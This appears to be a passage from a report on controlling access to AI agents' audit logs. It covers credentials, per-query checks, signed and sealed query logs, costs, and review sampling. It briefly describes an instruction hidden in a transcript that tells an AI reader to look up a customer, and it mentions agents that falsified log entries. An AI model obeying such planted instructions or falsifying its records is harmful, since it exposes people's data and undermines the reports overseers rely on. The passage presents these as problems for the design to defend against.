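| Records | All customers' permissions, payments and fare conditions, with codes for names | Permissions and payments from 2,000 random runs | Full transcripts of her own runs |
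| Dates | January to June 2026 | All of 2026 | Any |
| Purpose | Case 118, refundable fares | Testing the claim that agents never exceed a spending limit | Her own data, no reason needed |
| Expiry | 30 days | End of the audit | One hour |
| Who can revoke it | Legal department or a court | Accreditation body | Ana or the company |

The issuer signs the credential, so the gateway can check it without contacting anyone. But the signature stays valid even after the issuer revokes the credential. To handle revocation, the gateway can check each credential against a list of revoked ones, or issuers can keep credentials short-lived and renew them often. A one-hour credential suits Ana, who can sign in again. A case officer whose credential expired every hour would lose access whenever the issuing system broke down, so the list is better for case officers.

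Credential theft is a realistic danger. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026. In the architecture of Kuehlewind and Birkholz, an agent's credential works only with a private key stored on the agent's own system. If readers' credentials worked the same way, a thief who copied one from an e-mail could not use it.

A credential proves what the issuer approved, but not that the approval was lawful. Someone must also decide which issuers the gateway accepts. If the travel company decides, it can shut out a regulator by deleting one line from a list, and the regulator's access again depends on the company's consent.

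AI models that read logs need credentials too. METR and Redwood's investigators used copies of a model that directed further copies, and with one shared credential they would all have looked like the same person. In the architecture, an agent that delegates work passes on reduced permissions, and a record names both agents. An auditor's model could likewise give each copy access to fifty runs rather than 2,000, and the query log would show which copy had opened Ana's.

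### What the gateway checks

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which establishes whether they may have what they ask for. Many systems check both at sign-in and then let the user roam. The paper applies an older security principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every attempt at the moment it happens. It is concerned with agents that use tools, but readers of the trail call for the same treatment. For each query the gateway would:

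1. check the credential's signature, expiry and revocation, and that the reader holds the matching private key
2. compare the query with the scope, and refuse anything outside it
3. write the query into the log, including queries it refuses
4. fetch the answer, with the hashes that prove each entry belongs to the trail
5. add a fingerprint of the answer to the log, then release the answer.

The gateway should log each query before answering it. If it answered first and then crashed, the reader would have the records but the log would have no entry for the query. When the log is unavailable, the gateway should refuse to answer.

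Checking every query also limits the damage from instructions hidden in a transcript. A transcript includes whatever web pages and e-mails the agent read, and one of them might contain an instruction for any AI model reading it to look up a particular customer. If the auditor's model followed that instruction, the gateway would still refuse a search outside the auditor's scope.

How the company organises its logs affects how many records a reader has to open. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of labelled fields returned just the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, so a real investigation would be harder. Still, if those matches had been travellers' bookings, the text search would have exposed 78 people's bookings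 unnecessarily.

### The query log

The regulator's case officer might leave this record:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:05:10 |
| Credential | Case officer's, issued for case 118 |
| Purpose | Check whether agents bought the fare requested |
| Query | June bookings where the customer asked for a refundable fare and the airline's record shows another kind |
| Entries returned | Identifiers of 41 bookings |
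| Fingerprint of the result | 64-character hash |
| Link | Hash of the previous query record |

The query log lists the entries returned because the FBI's unlogged filter let analysts read messages without making what the system counted as a query. The fingerprint, a hash of the answer, lets anyone with a copy of the answer confirm that the gateway sent it. If the company later produced different bookings in court, the hashes would not match. With the fingerprint, the query log does not need to hold a second copy of 41 people's travel plans.

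The reader should sign the query and the gateway should sign the answer. Without the reader's signature, a company that runs the gateway could fabricate an embarrassing search and attribute it to the regulator.

Chaining the query records exposes later edits, but a dishonest keeper could maintain two complete chains, one for the company and one for the reviewer, and leave the officer's search for a neighbour out of one of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this kind of fork at ten positions. Neither hash chains nor Merkle trees detected it, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the forked log with roots published outside the system exposed the fork every time. The company and the reviewer should therefore each check their copy of the query log against the same published root.

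### Sealing a query until the investigation ends

A regulator may not want the company to see its queries during an investigation. It could seal them with a commitment, a hash that fixes what someone wrote without revealing it. The case officer's software picks a long random number and calculates:

seal = SHA-256(random number ‖ query)

The sign ‖ means the software joins the two end to end. The officer files the seal before the gateway answers, and the company receives the seal with the time and the credential number. When the investigation ends, the regulator opens the seal by publishing the query and the random number, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

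Without the random number, the company could hash the name of every customer and look for a match, which would take an ordinary computer seconds even for ten million names. Sharif's format has this weakness because it stores hashes of an agent's inputs without adding a random number. If an input contained only a price, a reader could find it by hashing every price up to €1,000.

Sealing keeps the regulator's query secret during the investigation and gives the regulator evidence of it afterwards. The regulator can then show that it asked about refunds on 3 December, before the company changed its agent.

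The seals assure the company that the regulator can't rewrite its searches later. The company can also count them, so the regulator can't hide how many searches found nothing. The drawback for the regulator is that the company could infer from 300 seals in one afternoon that something has caught the officer's interest. Sending the seals once a week would make the timing less precise.

A later reviewer can insist that the regulator open every seal, and any that stays closed is suspicious. The regulator might lose the random number needed to open a seal, or claim to have lost it, so it should deposit the numbers with a court or another third party from the start, with a date on which they must be released.

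Sealing a query hides it from everyone except whoever has to answer it. If the travel company runs the gateway, its computers must read the query to find the 41 bookings. To hide the query from the company, an independent keeper would have to run the gateway, and the regulator would have to trust the keeper with its suspicions. Alternatively, the regulator could download everything within its scope and search its own copy, but then nobody else could tell whether it had sealed every search.

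The European Commission has the same difficulty when it tests a model on the provider's servers, which must process its prompts. Sealing cannot replace the Commission's power under Article 2(3) to have logging disabled, but it could fill much of the gap this leaves in the record. The Commission could file a seal for each prompt with a third party, and the provider could check the full set once the case was over.

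### Secret court orders as a precedent

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for American courts. Judges can order technology companies to give police a user's data, and often keep the order secret so that the suspect does not find out. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, concerning 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many supposedly temporary secrecy orders, which then become permanent. He wanted each order to have a public cover sheet with a few general facts.

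Frankle and colleagues replace the cover sheet with commitments on a public, append-only ledger. Judges, police and companies each post commitments to what they did. A court can add the date on which secrecy ends, so that the public knows when to ask for the document. Two further techniques let outsiders learn something in the meantime:

- A zero-knowledge argument proves that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, for example that a request to a company follows from a judge's order.
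- Secure multiparty computation lets the courts calculate a joint statistic without showing one another their figures, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times.

The researchers built working versions of both and found them efficient enough for the federal courts, which had about 900 judges.

Their design assumes that police may forge orders. They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A company that could read such a ledger could have checked for the court's own entry before complying.

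Only the reader and the gateway write to the sealed query log, so it has fewer independent witnesses. Regulators could adopt separate postings by having the legal department file a commitment to the scope it approved. The case officer could then attach a zero-knowledge argument that each sealed query stayed within that scope, and the company could check it while the investigation continued. This would work for a limit that can be expressed as a formula, such as "bookings from June", but not for "only what the case requires".

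### What it costs

The published measurements mostly concern recording what agents do, not what readers do, but the computing work is much the same.

| System | Work done for each action | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif's format | Hash and sign the record | About 2 milliseconds; 0.5 to 2 kilobytes |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Structure, chain and batch the record | Median of 0.05 milliseconds; 512 bytes |
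| Aegis, reported by Nian and colleagues | Check a tool call against policy, then write a signed record | Median of 8.3 milliseconds; 23.1 for the slowest 1% |

Sharif's figure is higher than the Flight Recorder's mainly because signing takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, and Sharif's design signs every event while the Flight Recorder signs once per hundred. Aegis is the most similar to a gateway for log readers, and its delay is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to reply. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. A gateway with a similar error rate would refuse about one legitimate query in 80, so readers need a quick way to appeal.

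Publishing the roots can be cheap, depending on the ledger. For 100,000 events in batches of a hundred, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated a cost of $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Ten million bookings a day like Ana's would produce 110 million events, so publishing their roots on the cheaper network would cost about $2,500 a day. Batches of a thousand would reduce that to about $250, but would give the company longer to alter events before it published their root.

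None of these figures includes the people who review the query log, who would probably cost more than the computers.

### How many queries a reviewer has to read

Suppose a share *p* of all queries is improper and a reviewer reads *n* of them, chosen at random from a large log. The chance that the sample contains at least one improper query is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of queries are improper and the reviewer reads 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. It falls quickly when misuse is rarer:

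| Share of queries that are improper | Chance that 300 include one | Queries to read for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

Random checks are thus good at revealing that an organisation is careless and poor at catching one officer who looks up a neighbour once.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every improper query reviewed. If the reviewer recognises only a share *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With 1% of queries improper and 300 reviewed, that chance is 91% if the reviewer recognises 80% of improper queries, and 26% if the reviewer recognises 10%.

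*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related calculation for companies' privacy controls. An auditor who inspects eight of 20 controls and recognises 80% of faults has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and 69% over three. The book recommends automated checks and inspecting the riskiest controls first, rather than hiring more auditors. The same advice fits query logs. If a reviewer reads 300 of 10,000 queries each month and recognises 80% of the improper ones, an officer who makes one improper search a month has a 75% chance of going undetected for a year. Always reviewing repeated searches for one person, and searches made at night, would catch many such officers sooner.

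Software can do this first selection, but it may raise more false alarms than reviewers have time to check. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 queries are improper, and a program flags 90 of them along with 5% of the proper ones. The reviewer then has 585 flagged queries and time for 300, of which about 46 will be improper. If the program wrongly flagged only 1% of the proper queries, there would be 189 flagged queries and the reviewer could read them all. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of regulators and firms. In the model, when human review is scarce, a partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterring violations, and the rate of false alarms matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

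In a 2026 model by the economists Gans and Holden, more frequent audits can lead the remaining violators to conceal more. An officer who expects a review might look up a former partner by flight and date instead of by name, and cite a real case. Suppose the reviewer raises the sample from 300 queries to 600, but better disguises reduce the share of improper queries recognised from 80% to 30%. If 1% of queries are improper, the chance of catching at least one falls from 91% to 84%. The extra reviews may still have deterred some people, so the reviewer can't tell from the number of catches alone whether they helped.

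### What the design cannot prove

A log can be intact and still incomplete. In an example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external e-mails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The right verdict on that e-mail is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. Better cryptography would not help. Hashes would also have preserved the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified, just as they would preserve true ones.

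Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not guarantee completeness. Nian and colleagues describe a partial remedy for missing logs that involves hiding statistical signals in the text agents write. In tests with four to six agents, an auditor could attribute 82–87% of the text to the right agent without a log. But developers have to build in the signals beforehand, and the signals show only which agent wrote a passage, not whether an action was allowed.

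Zhao and colleagues recommend fixing four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy, the scope, the records with their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. They apply this to companies' claims about agents, but it suits a regulator's claims about its own staff just as well. "Our officers search only for open cases" might become:

| Element | Checkable version |
| --- | --- |
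| Policy | Search rules, version 3: every query must belong to a case that was open at the time |
| Scope | All queries of the travel company's trail in November 2026 |
| Records and writers | Query log, written by the gateway; case register, written by the regulator's registry; storage log, written by the cloud company |
| Verdict | One query with no open case disproves the claim. To support it, a reviewer must match every reading in the storage log to a query, and every query to a case |

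If the registry had lost its November entries, no one could determine whether the claim was true, and the loss would itself be a failing.

The table includes the storage log because the gateway can't record readings that bypass it. A database administrator might open the files directly, or someone might restore a backup on another computer. Encrypting the entries so that only the gateway can decrypt them would make this harder. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly suggest running the software that records agents' actions in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which version is running. They have not built this system, and a stolen hardware key would defeat it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also admit that their architecture fails if the operators of all its parts collude.

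A reader's stated purpose is the hardest thing to check. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match real events, and this is especially true of motives. Suppose the case officer, for personal reasons, decodes the name of a neighbour who bought a ticket from the travel company in June. The officer holds a valid credential, case 118 is open, the booking is within its scope, and every hash will match. The misuse would come to light only if a reviewer asked why the officer had decoded only that customer's name, or if the neighbour saw the entry and recognised who made it.
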